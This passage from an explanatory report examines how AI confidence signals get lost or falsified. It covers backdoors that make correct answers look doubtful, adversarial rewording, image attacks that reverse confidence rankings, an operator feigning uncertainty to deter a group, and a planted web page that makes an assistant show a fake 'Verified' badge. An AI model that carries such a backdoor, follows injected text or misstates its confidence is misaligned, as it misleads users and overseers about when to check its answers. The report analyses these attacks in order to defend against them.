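| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to draw broad conclusions. It roughly doubled the odds across the whole study, though it seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for science summaries because none of its versions differed significantly from the original texts. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet narrowly missed significance, and its summaries contained broad conclusions twice as often as the abstracts did.

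Summarising doesn't have to broaden claims. When experts summarised full-length medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, their conclusions did not differ significantly in breadth from those of the originals. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that preference training may be partly responsible, because raters may favour confident statements that apply widely, but their study did not test this explanation.

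Some of the changes counted in the study are harmless. Saying that coffee "does not increase" irregular heartbeats is broader than saying it "did not increase" them, but many readers would take both to mean the same thing. The models also often kept hedges such as "suggests" and "may" in the broadened claims, so the study shows that summaries lose limits on scope, but not how often they lose hedges.

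### One claim through three rewrites

Small changes add up when each writer works from the previous version. In this invented example, a researcher's note becomes a summary, then a briefing, then an action plan.

| Version | Text | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "In an unblinded trial of 120 adults, drug X shortened hospital stays by about a day. There is about a 60% chance that the effect is real." | – |
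| Summary | "A small trial found that drug X shortened hospital stays by about a day." | The 60% and the lack of blinding |
| Briefing | "Drug X shortens hospital stays by about a day." | The small trial and the past tense |
| Action plan | "Use drug X to shorten hospital stays." | The size of the effect |

An editor who compared each version only with the one before it might approve all three changes. The doctor who reads the action plan cannot tell that the original gave a 40% chance of no real effect. A reviewer would have to compare the last version with the first to notice that this uncertainty was lost.

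Uncertainty can also be lost when AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps, pass results to one another. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the receiving program often accepts only one answer, search query or form value. An agent that has found two plausible dates must enter one of them, and the next agent receives it as the date. *LProp* (2026) warns that later steps may then treat a tentative judgement as a reliable premise and fail to check it.

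Suppose one agent finds a document, a second extracts a figure from it and a third draws a conclusion. Each step has an 80% chance of being right if the earlier ones were, and the conclusion is right only if all three steps are. The conclusion then has a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance of being right. If the agents pass on only their results, the third can correctly estimate the reliability of its own step and still report 80% confidence in the conclusion, which is too high even though no one has tampered with it.

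Passing a confidence score along with each result helps only if the score stays attached to the right claim. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes cases in which the score is passed on but its link to the claim is lost. In the drug example, a later agent could receive "about a day, 60%" and take the 60% to be the chance that the saving is exactly one day. A full explanation would prevent this, but *LProp* notes that it raises the cost by giving every later step more text to process.

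Instructions can weaken in the same way. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) found that restrictions on agents weakened when a handoff summarised them or placed them after a deadline. A sensible precaution is to keep the original claim and its confidence level in a record that later agents can read but not rewrite, though they would still have to consult it.

### The Butler Review

People also lose caveats, including people whose job is to weigh evidence. In September 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons to support its case for stronger action against the country. The dossier drew on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which brings together intelligence for ministers. Lord Butler's review, published in July 2004, found that the dossier had left out important warnings about the limits of the intelligence.

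Salon (2004) compares the dossier with a JIC draft from 9 September 2002, about two weeks before publication. According to the draft, officials "know little about Iraq's CBW [chemical and biological weapons] work since late 1998". The dossier said only that intelligence rarely gives a complete account, and added that this intelligence built on what was already known. That caveat could apply to almost any intelligence, much as "I am an AI" can accompany any medical answer, and it left out the particular gap in the evidence that the draft had named.

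Butler concluded that the language may have given readers the impression of "fuller and firmer intelligence than was the case", as RFE/RL (2004) reported. He called the omission of the JIC's warnings a serious weakness. The Independent also quotes him criticising the omission of a qualifier about aluminium tubes Iraq had sought. Leaving it out strengthened the impression that the tubes might be for a nuclear programme.

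The review also found problems that no caveat in the dossier could have fixed. According to the Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* (2004), it faulted the intelligence service for failing to scrutinise reports from its human sources properly. The comparison with AI summaries is imperfect, because the dossier's writers were making a public case for a policy. But like the doctor with the action plan, the dossier's readers could not see what earlier versions had said.

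*Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, part of the official Iraq Inquiry's report, quotes testimony that the front page of every JIC assessment since the Butler Review has carried a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence. Readers of the main judgements therefore have the caveats on the same page. The box can still get lost if someone copies only the judgements into another document.

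### False warnings and habit

Even if a warning is preserved through training and every rewrite, it can fail because the user has learned to ignore it. This is most likely when errors are rare. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong, and flags 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones as uncertain. That produces 18 true warnings and 98 false ones, so only about 16% of flagged answers are wrong.

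If 200 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same detector would produce 180 true warnings and 80 false ones, so 69% of flagged answers would be wrong. Warnings can therefore become less believable as an AI becomes more accurate, even if the detector works as well as before.

Hospital prescribing software has warned doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations for decades, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a rise in the override rate for allergy alerts at two medical centres, from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

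Doctors can have high override rates without making mistakes. At one hospital described in the first review, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later check classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant. A doctor with perfect judgement would have overridden about 44 of the 48. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts can turn overriding into a habit and cause clinicians to miss true ones.

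Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. A doctor may have too much information to sort useful alerts from useless ones, or may stop responding to an alert after seeing it many times. A lighter workload could help an overloaded doctor, but one who has seen the same false alert 50 times needs the software to stop showing it.

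However, doctors still seem to take some account of the situation when they override alerts. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* analysed 102,887 alerts in an emergency department, where doctors overrode 63.8% overall, 57.1% for the most severely ill patients and 68.6% for the least ill. Senior doctors overrode 55.9%, compared with 64.2% for residents. These override rates alone can't show whether doctors dismissed the right alerts.

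These alerts mostly follow fixed rules about drugs and patients and do not report an AI's confidence, but users of AI tools can react similarly. One programmer in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study ignored the highlights because there were so many. Ignoring warnings can be harmful even when most of them are false. If a check takes 10 minutes and a missed error wastes 100, a flag that is right 16% of the time is still worth checking, because checking saves time on average when more than 10% of flags are right.

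Users can therefore catch more errors in practice with a less sensitive flag. Suppose users check only 30% of the flags in the first example. They find about five of the 20 errors, although the system flagged 18. A less sensitive flag might appear on only 12 of the wrong answers and 10 of the correct ones. If users then trust it enough to check 90% of the flags, they find about 11 errors and make 20 checks instead of 35.

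The hospital that averaged 48 alerts per admission made a similar change, withdrawing its system and redesigning it with more selective criteria. This cut alerts by 75% and made clinicians more willing to accept them. Such a change is worthwhile only if few of the discarded alerts are serious, so a designer has to measure which true warnings the stricter criteria would miss.

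## Attacks on the confidence estimate

Training, summaries and habit can weaken a confidence signal unintentionally, but an attacker can weaken it deliberately, and at the earliest stage, when the system produces its estimate. The number is then wrong even though the interface displays it accurately and the user follows a sensible rule for checking.

### What the attacker can reach

Attacks on the confidence estimate differ in what the attacker controls and in whether they raise or lower it. The examples in the table are invented.

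| The attacker controls | Making wrong answers look certain | Making correct answers look doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, or the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) | Publish a modified model that is always sure about one company's products | Publish a modified model that loses confidence when a certain phrase appears |
| The input | Alter a photograph so that an automatic gate accepts a wrong reading of it | Reword a question so that the model hesitates over an answer it had right |
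| A document that the system looks up | Plant web pages that repeat a false claim | Plant a page that disputes a true claim |

People rely too much on wrong answers that look certain and too little on correct answers that look doubtful. If a gate sends doubtful answers to human reviewers, an attacker could also overwhelm the reviewers by making many correct answers look doubtful.

The evidence on retrieved documents is indirect. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) tested models that reason about images and found that misleading text in the prompt substantially lowered the probability they gave to the right answer. Telling the models they could override the text partly restored that probability. Retrieved documents also enter a model's prompt as text, so a planted page could plausibly have the same effect, but the experiment did not involve retrieval.

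Exposing confidence scores can help an attacker, and *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) calls for defences that keep the benefits of calibration without making new attacks possible.

### Why accuracy tests can miss an attack

An attack can change the confidence in an answer without changing the answer. System B, the invented system used earlier, gets 800 of 1,000 answers right. An attacker could raise the confidence of its 170 doubtful wrong answers from 57.5% to 95% and lower the confidence of 170 correct answers from 95% to 57.5%.

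| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers among the 600 marked 95% | 570 | 400 |
| Correct answers among the 400 marked 57.5% | 230 | 400 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Average confidence | 80% | 80% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.34 |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.25 |

Accuracy and average confidence are unchanged, so a test that measures only those two would not detect the attack. The user now checks 400 answers marked doubtful, all of which are correct, and misses all 200 errors. At the earlier figures of 10 minutes per check and 100 minutes per missed error, the total loss rises from 7,000 minutes to 24,000. A user who ignored the confidence signal and accepted every answer would lose only 20,000 minutes.

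A test of calibration or discrimination would expose the change, provided that the attack is active during the test.

### A backdoor that creates doubt

*Uncertainty is Fragile* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that tampering with a language model's training can alter its uncertainty. The researchers planted a backdoor, a behaviour that occurs only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. When the trigger was present, the model usually chose the same answer as it would have without it, but gave the other options much more probability, so a correct answer looked like a guess.

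The team attacked four open models: Qwen2-7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-34B. They needed only 2,000 multiple-choice questions for the altered training. They then tested the models on questions about document summaries, which that training had not included. Accuracy was similar with and without the trigger.

The attack counted as successful on a question if the trigger raised the model's uncertainty. Zeng and colleagues measured this both from the answer probabilities and from the size of the prediction set, and used the lower of the two success rates. With the simplest kind of trigger, the rate was 100% for three models and 97.2% for Yi-34B. (The paper's abstract gives 100% for all four.)

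Any rise in uncertainty counted as a success, so the rates measure how often the attack worked but not how strongly. On medical exam questions, the rate for Mistral-7B fell to 57.2%, while the rates for the other three models stayed high. A harmless change of wording could raise uncertainty on up to half the questions by chance, so 57.2% is weak evidence that the backdoor carried over to medical questions in that model.

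The researchers tried three defences on Mistral-7B. Further training on 2,000 clean questions left the attack's success rate at 100%. Filtering unusual words out of the input reduced the rate to 98%, and deleting the 20% of the model's parameters closest to zero reduced it to 76.8%.

The experiment covered only multiple-choice questions and only attacks that raise uncertainty. A backdoor that made wrong answers look certain could do more harm, because users would have less reason to check them. The study also measured confidence from token probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the model's stated confidence would also fall.

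### Lowering stated confidence through the prompt

An attacker who can't alter the model may still be able to alter the text it receives. Obadinma and Zhu used software to search for small changes to a question, such as synonyms or typing errors, that would lower the model's stated confidence. They tested 200 questions from each of three sets, which covered medicine, common misconceptions and everyday reasoning. They ran the tests on Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and repeated some of them on two larger models.

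The table shows the results for a method that replaced, swapped and removed words.

| Models | Average fall in confidence | Questions with a fall | Average fall on those questions | Correct answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.6 points | 42.5% | 17.6 points | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.7 points | 32.5% | 13.2 points | 26.6% | 61.5% |
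| GPT-4o | 4.8 points | 37.9% | 11.1 points | 13.3% | 32.5% |

These effects are much smaller than the paper's headline figure of "up to a 30% reduction". That figure comes from adding words to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The largest drop in confidence was 29.5 points, for one combination of model, question set and prompting method. On average, the same technique lowered confidence by 10.3 points in Llama 3 8B and 1.6 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

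Unlike the backdoor, these attacks often changed the answer, so an accuracy test could detect many of them. The changed answers also make the results harder to interpret, because lower confidence is appropriate when a reworded question leads the model from a right answer to a wrong one. Obadinma and Zhu found that confidence changed most when the answer changed, but they also report that the attacks left the models noticeably underconfident.

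Stated confidence can also be too stable. When the researchers removed most of the words from a question, average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level. When they tried sentences that other researchers had designed to cause errors, accuracy fell, but confidence dropped by at most 5%.

Harmless rewording has a modest effect by comparison. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence stayed fairly stable across varied prompts, though rewording the request for a confidence rating changed it more than rewording the request for an answer. It was less stable in models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. The larger effects in Obadinma and Zhu's study came from a deliberate search for damaging changes.

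Most of the defences Obadinma and Zhu tried did little or made things worse. One rephrased every prompt, and another made random changes to it and combined the results. Both altered the model's confidence even on unattacked questions. In one test, rephrasing raised average confidence on these questions by 24.8 points. Two filters meant to catch suspicious prompts let most of the attacks through. They did not design any of the attacks to raise confidence. They thought this was possible, but that a large increase would be harder to achieve because the models were already so confident.

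### Attacks on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either experiment on the leading models of 2026. The closest recent work is *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026), which attacked four open models that answer questions about images and have 2 to 12 billion parameters. The attack slightly changed the image and had to leave the model's answer identical, character for character.

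Researchers tested seven ways of estimating confidence, including token probabilities and separately trained predictors, on three sets of questions. Before the attack, the typical AUROC for each combination of model and question set was between 0.72 and 0.83. An attacker who knew which answers were correct could reduce it to 0.09 or less, so that wrong answers almost always ranked above correct ones in confidence.

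A real attacker usually won't know which answers are correct, so the researchers tried an attack that used the model's own confidence as a guide, lowering high confidence scores and raising low ones. On the two of the seven methods where they could test this fairly, the AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46, which is less extreme but still worse than chance. A signal that separates correct from incorrect answers well also gives this attacker a better guide to which scores to raise and which to lower.

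The attacks also weakened an automatic gate that Khanmohammadi and colleagues had set to accept 10% of wrong answers under normal conditions. Under attack, the gate accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. After adjusting for the models' normal error rate, they found that the system was less accurate with the gate than if it had accepted every answer.

The attacker needed access to the model's internals to calculate the changes to the image. That access is easy to get with an open model and much harder with one available only through a company's service. The main results also leave out stated confidence and agreement among repeated samples, so they don't show that every confidence signal is this easy to reverse.

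Work on leading models has mostly examined whether users can talk a model out of its answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Most resisted pressure significantly better than ordinary chat models, but misleading suggestions worked on all of them. A defence that relied on the model's own confidence had helped ordinary models but failed on reasoning models, because their long reasoning made them overconfident. The defence worked better when random values replaced the real confidence values.

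Asking a model to rate its confidence may make its answers easier to change. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) had models state their confidence along with their answers during persuasive conversations. Models became less resistant to persuasion in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set. The effect varied widely, and GPT-4o mini's resistance fell by an average of 18.7 percentage points.

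### Operators who feign uncertainty

The organisation that runs an AI system can also falsify the system's confidence estimates. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid a certain group of customers. Openly refusing them could attract a regulator's attention, so the lender alters its model to report low confidence for that group, then puts those applicants through a slow, demanding review until many give up. The regulator sees few refusals, and the lender can say it was being careful.

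Rabanser and colleagues showed that this is technically possible by training models to lower their confidence for chosen groups while still predicting the right outcome. The table gives three of their tests. Its last two columns show the model's calibration error before and after the change, and the time the proposed check takes for each case.

| Prediction | Group targeted | Accuracy | ECE | Time per case |
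|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a borrower will repay | Under-35s with low credit scores who want a home improvement loan | 91.7% → 91.8% | 0.009 → 0.029 | 0.42 seconds |
| Whether someone earns over $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 85.0% → 84.9% | 0.011 → 0.023 | 0.73 seconds |
| Age from a photograph | White men | 56.9% → 57.0% | 0.067 → 0.173 | 333 seconds |

Accuracy hardly changed, even within the targeted groups, so an audit of accuracy alone would not reveal a problem. But the model became poorly calibrated for these groups, because it was right about their members far more often than its confidence implied.

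An auditor could measure this directly with full access to the model, but companies may refuse to hand over a valuable secret. The proposed check uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data:

1. The operator commits to a particular model, which prevents it from substituting another one during the audit.
2. The auditor supplies cases with known outcomes.
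3. The operator runs the model on them and proves that the confidence scores really came from it.
4. The proof sorts the cases into bands by confidence and compares the average confidence in each band with the accuracy.
5. The auditor learns only whether the gap in every band is within an agreed limit.

The check can work only if the auditor's cases include enough people from the targeted group. Rabanser and colleagues found that detection became less reliable as they removed people from that group from the test set. They recommend treating a failed check as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of dishonesty, because models can be badly calibrated by accident.

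An operator could also hide the targeted people among others whose low confidence scores are accurate. For example, a model might mark 500 applicants at 60% confidence and be right about 94 of the 100 targeted applicants and 240 of the other 400. Its accuracy across all 500 would be 66.8%, only 6.8 points above the stated confidence, so an auditor who allows a gap of 10 points would pass it. Checking the targeted group separately would reveal a gap of 34 points, but the auditor would have to know which group to check.

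Computing time is another obstacle. At the rates in the table, checking 1,000 loan cases would take seven minutes on a laptop, but 1,000 photographs would take nearly four days. The study did not test large language models, which are much bigger than the image model.

### Defences and their limits

Controlling training data and weights is the most direct defence against a backdoor. A hospital could accept models only from a known developer and verify that its copy matches the official release. This is safer than trying to remove a backdoor later, because retraining on clean questions did not remove the one in Zeng and colleagues' experiment. But the hospital still has to trust the developer. A cryptographic proof of how the developer trained the model could reduce the need for trust, but Rabanser and colleagues say that existing methods are practical only for simple models.

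Testing calibration on trusted cases can reveal a model whose confidence is wrong all the time, but not a backdoor whose trigger is absent from those cases or an attack on later inputs. *Certainty robustness* (2026) tested four models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and found that good calibration scores did not guarantee that a model's answers would remain stable when a user challenged them.

Operators can partly close this gap by checking a random sample of answers while the system is in use, including those with high confidence. Before the attack on System B, a sample of 60 answers marked 95% would contain about three errors. Afterwards it would contain about 20, an increase reviewers would easily notice. But a random sample is unlikely to reveal an attack on only a few answers. If the attacker had changed six of the 600 answers in that group, the sample would probably contain at most one of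 them, and reviewers would take it for an ordinary mistake.

When an independent estimator, such as a second model, judges the first model's answers, an attacker must deceive both. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that this defense worked while the attacker had no access to the second model. It became less reliable once the attacker could query that model, and an attacker with full access to the model's workings could reverse its confidence too. An operator who uses a second model should therefore keep it private. The researchers also trained predictors to resist the attack, but any predictor that became more resistant lost the information that had made it useful.

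Separate models can also make the same mistakes without any attack. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had models estimate whether an AI agent had completed its task successfully. Even when instructed to look for problems, three models agreed on 44% of cases and were right in only 38% of those. Agreement between a model and its checker is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, especially if they learned from similar data.

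Prediction sets can offer a mathematical guarantee against limited changes to the input. The earlier sets of diagnoses had a cut-off of 15% and a coverage of 90%. If the designer can prove that no change within a given limit moves any probability by more than five percentage points, lowering the cut-off to 10% preserves that coverage. The set for the scan in that example would then contain three diagnoses instead of two, because it would now include heart failure, at 12%.

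The guarantee applies only to changes within the limit, which is easier to define for the brightness of a pixel than for the wording of a question. It also covers only whether the right answer is on the list, so an attacker can still make the list longer, which is one way Zeng and colleagues measured their attack's success. Khanmohammadi and colleagues note that no existing guarantee ensures that confidence will still separate correct answers from wrong ones, and they leave open whether anyone can build a signal that is both informative and resistant to attack.

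## Hiding or faking the warning on the screen

An interface can hide the model's confidence estimate or show a reassuring number in its place. The user may then make a bad decision even though the estimate was right and nobody had tampered with the model.

### The cost of a muted flag

Suppose a fault in the display makes System B show 95% beside all 1,000 answers, including the 400 that it actually rates at 57.5%. As before, a check takes 10 minutes and a missed error loses 100, so the user checks only answers shown below 90%. No answer is now shown below 90%, so they check none.

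| What the user sees | Answers checked | Errors missed | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct confidence for each answer | 400 | 30 | 7,000 minutes |
| No confidence, but a known accuracy of 80% | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 minutes |
| 95% beside every answer | 0 | 200 | 20,000 minutes |

The broken display is twice as bad as having no display at all. A user who knows only that System B is right 80% of the time checks everything, while a user who trusts the display checks only the outputs it flags.

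The fault can do this much harm by hiding only some of the flags. Each doubtful answer that loses its flag saves the user a 10-minute check but carries a 42.5% chance of a 100-minute error, so it adds 32.5 minutes on average. Once 93 of the 400 flags have disappeared, the total passes 10,000 minutes and the user would be better off without the display. With 80 missing, the display is still slightly better than having none.

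This comparison assumes that people without a signal would be careful. Someone who would accept all 1,000 answers regardless loses 20,000 minutes with a muted flag or no flag. If System B were right more than 90% of the time overall, even a careful user with no display would accept everything, so a muted flag would leave that user no worse off.

Users might notice that the flags have stopped, but only if flags are common. System B normally flags four in ten of its answers. If the doubtful answers come in random order and the flag is working, the chance of six answers in a row without a flag is less than 5%, and for 20 in a row it is about one in 27,000. A system that needs to flag only 1% of its answers would have to give about 300 in a row without a flag for the run to be as unlikely as six from System B.

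### The Boeing 737 MAX alert

In a well-documented aviation case, a configuration error disabled a warning. The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, and a message should warn the pilots when the sensors disagree. This alert works as an uncertainty flag because it shows that at least one sensor is wrong, but not which one. According to FlightGlobal's *Lion 737 Max crew not alerted to sensor misalignment*, it appears when the readings differ by at least 10° for 10 seconds. Boeing had installed the alert on every new aircraft of the previous 737 generation from 2006 and carried it over to the MAX.

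On the MAX, however, the software showed the alert only if the airline had also bought an optional indicator that displays the angle itself. Only about a fifth of buyers had done so, according to Aviation Today's *Boeing Knew the AOA Disagree Alert on the 737 MAX Didn’t Work* (2019), so the other 80% flew without a working alert, although it was supposed to be a standard feature. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided that the alert was not necessary for safe operation, and did not tell the airlines or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

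Lion Air flight 610, which lacked the alert, left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its sensors 21° apart, more than twice the difference needed to trigger the alert. It crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which also lacked the alert, crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

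Business Jet Traveler reports that the official investigation into the first crash, the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, named the missing alert as a contributing factor. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that without the alert, the crew could not record that the sensors disagreed. The same sensor fault had already caused trouble on the aircraft's previous flight, and a logged disagreement would have pointed the engineers towards it.

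The missing alert did not cause the crashes by itself. MCAS, a flight control system that the pilots' manuals did not mention, acted on the reading of a single sensor. Maintenance staff also failed to notice that a replacement sensor was miscalibrated, and the report criticised the FAA for relying too heavily on Boeing employees to oversee the certification of MCAS. Creedy (2019), in *Boeing knew of 737 MAX indicator problem in 2017*, says it is unclear whether working alerts would have changed the outcome. Pilots in an emergency may already face several warnings at once, and the NTSB's recommendations after the crashes dealt partly with how multiple alerts affect pilots' performance.

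The case is relevant to AI displays because pilots had no way to see that the alert wasn't working. On an aircraft with a working alert, a blank display meant that the sensors agreed. On the others, the display stayed blank whether or not they agreed. An AI answer without an uncertainty flag is ambiguous in the same way, since the system may be confident in the answer or the flag may have failed.

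### How an AI interface can lose or fake a flag

Several ordinary software features could suppress a confidence signal. The examples in the table are invented, and the last column gives the reason to take each route seriously.

| Route | Example | Why it is credible |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A manager lowers the cut-off for flags from 60% to 55%, and all 400 of System B's flags vanish | Boeing's alert shows that configuration can disable a warning |
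| Default | A confidence score arrives late, and the screen treats a missing score as "no warning" | Many displays use a blank to mean that all is well |
| Instructions | A company tells its chatbot never to write "I'm not sure" | Standing instructions can change a model's stated confidence |
| Untrusted content | A web page tells the assistant to describe its claims as verified | Retrieved text enters the same prompt as the user's request |
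| Placement | The flag sits at the bottom of a panel that most users never open | Google has placed a health disclaimer this way |
| Export | A spreadsheet includes the answers but not the column of scores | Copied text often loses its metadata |

Only the placement example has a documented counterpart in an AI product. The Guardian found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, showed no disclaimer when they first gave users medical advice. According to the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, the warning appeared only if users clicked "Show more", below all the additional advice and in smaller, lighter type.

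That warning was a general disclaimer, so moving it to the top would not have told users which summaries were wrong. But a flag on a particular answer would be just as easy to miss in the same position. If one reader in five opened the full summary, at least four in five would miss a flag there about a wrong dose.

The other routes are plausible risks for AI products, and some could begin with good intentions. For example, a team might lower its cut-off because users are tired of false warnings. That can be sensible, but in System B's case it would remove the flags from answers that are wrong 42.5% of the time. The estimates would still be correct, so anyone who tested only those would miss the problem.

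Scores may also be missing most often for the answers that most need checking. Suppose a separate program scores each answer and the screen waits one second for the result. Long answers to difficult questions take the longest to score, so they would be the most likely to appear without a flag. A display that treats late scores as high confidence would then be least reliable on those answers.

An instruction to sound certain affects only the words the model writes. If the interface also shows a separately calculated score, the user still has a warning, though it contradicts the tone of the answer. If the model's hedges are the only signal, the instruction leaves the user with no warning. Obadinma and Zhu used the system prompt to lower stated confidence but didn't try to raise it, so their results don't show how far an instruction could raise it.

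Untrusted content can go beyond removing a hedge and falsify the confidence shown to the user. Many chat interfaces turn the model's text into headings, tables and icons, so a malicious web page could lead an assistant to print a green tick and the words "Verified: 98% confidence" beside an answer whose real score is 57.5%. This works without changing the estimate. If the genuine score appears in the same style, the user can't tell which is real.

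Losing the column of confidence scores from a spreadsheet is less deceptive than filling it with false 95s, because the recipient isn't falsely reassured and may decide to check every answer. But someone who never learns that the scores existed has no reason to ask for them, and may assume the list is finished and already reviewed.

### Dark patterns

A dark pattern is a deceptive or manipulative design choice that may undermine users' autonomy or well-being. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) identifies 37 that could apply to chatbots. The report, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights nonprofit, groups them into five areas: exploiting data and memory, misleading users with information, prolonging use, simulating emotional connection, and pressing users to spend money.

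None of the 37 is defined as hiding a confidence signal, but five come close. The last column below describes how each of the five might affect such a signal.

| Pattern | Meaning | Possible effect on a confidence signal |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | Presenting false information confidently as fact | A wrong answer appears without any expression of doubt |
| Misrepresenting | Stating false information about the company's own product | Users who hear that the chatbot never makes things up ignore its flags |
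| Selective framing | Emphasising some information and omitting the rest | The answer gives the evidence for a claim and leaves out the reasons for doubt |
| Reduced friction | Making one choice easy and obscuring the alternatives | "Accept" is a large button, and "See confidence" is small grey text |
| Bad defaults | Preselecting settings that benefit the company | Flags stay off until the user finds the setting |

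Some of these patterns already exist in other forms. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which chatbots falsely told users that they never hallucinate. They also describe a ChatGPT pop-up that suggests taking a break after a long session. "Keep chatting" is a large black button, while the option to leave is small text with no button, reading "This was helpful". The same layout could steer a user past a warning, although this pop-up is unrelated to confidence.

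The report can't show how common such designs are or how much harm they do. Its researchers gathered dark patterns from earlier work on other technologies, kept those relevant to chatbots and looked for examples to illustrate them, some of which came from their own prompts. They point out that a chatbot can produce a dark pattern that no designer intended.

A missed error harms the user equally whether someone hid the flag on purpose or by accident, but the remedy depends on intent. Testing can catch flags hidden by accident, but a company that hides its flags to make a product look better has little reason to test for hidden ones. The report's recommendations cover privacy, autonomy, emotional manipulation and financial harm, but do not include keeping confidence signals visible.

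### Safeguards for the display

A browser draws its own address bar, so a web page can't easily rewrite it. An AI interface could treat confidence the same way. The estimator would send its score straight to a part of the screen that the model's text can't change, so an instruction to sound certain or a fake green tick in the answer would leave the score unchanged. This would not stop a manager from changing the threshold. It also wouldn't help much if the only available score were the model's stated confidence, because that number comes from the generated text.

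The score also has to stay with the answer it describes. Software can do this with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the exact text:

1. The system calculates a fingerprint of the question and the answer.
2. It stores the fingerprint with the confidence score and signs both, so that nobody can alter either without detection.
3. Before showing the score, the interface calculates the fingerprint again from the text on the screen.
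4. If the two fingerprints differ, the interface withholds the score.

If the model recommends a starting dose of 100 mg with 95% confidence and someone later changes the dose to 500 mg, the fingerprints no longer match, so the 95% can't appear with the wrong dose. However, correcting a comma also removes the score, and the system then has to estimate it again. The fingerprint needs to include the question as well, because a score that is right for one question can be wrong for another with the same answer.

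When a score is missing or no longer matches, the screen should show "confidence unavailable" rather than a blank. If the estimator failed on all 1,000 of System B's answers, a user who saw that message could go back to checking everything and lose 10,000 minutes instead of 20,000. If it failed only on the 400 doubtful answers, the user would check those and lose the usual 7,000. But if the message appeared every few minutes, people would soon ignore it.

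The software should record who changes a threshold, when and why. It could also show the consequences before it saves the change. For System B, it would show that lowering the cut-off from 60% to 55% removes 400 flags, 170 of them on wrong answers. A log doesn't prevent a bad decision, and it is of limited use if only the people who made the decision can read it. Boeing, for example, knew that its alert didn't work, but the airlines did not.

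Operators can also test the warning by regularly entering questions on which the system is known to have low confidence, then checking that the warning appears on the screen and in exported files. The test has to cover every configuration that customers use. A product with three apps, two languages and one optional panel has 12 configurations. On the 737 MAX, simulating readings 21° apart on an aircraft without the optional indicator would have revealed that no message appeared.

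A small number of test cases can catch a serious fault. System B's display becomes worse than nothing when it loses 93 of its 400 flags, or about 23%. If the fault strikes at random, 12 test cases have a 96% chance of including at least one missing flag:

$$1-(1-0.23)^{12}\approx 0.96$$

A fault that affects only one kind of question can escape all 12, so the cases should cover different topics and answer lengths.

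Of these safeguards, tying a score to its source has the most closely related experimental support. The cryptographic check by Rabanser and colleagues proves which model produced a set of scores. They tested whether an auditor could trust the scores, not whether users saw each score beside the answer it belonged to.

For the other safeguards, the arithmetic and the Boeing case are good reasons to expect a benefit, but they are weaker evidence than a trial with users. Experiments such as those by Kim and colleagues and Warren and colleagues kept their displays working throughout, so they measured how people respond to a signal but not whether people notice when it stops. The estimate that "confidence unavailable" would save 10,000 minutes also assumes that users respond by checking. A useful trial would switch off the signal partway through, show the message to half the participants and a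 blank to the rest, and compare how many errors each group missed.

### Articles 13 to 15 of the EU AI Act

Articles 13 to 15 of the EU AI Act include rules on whether people can understand and oversee an AI system, but they apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because it makes mistakes.

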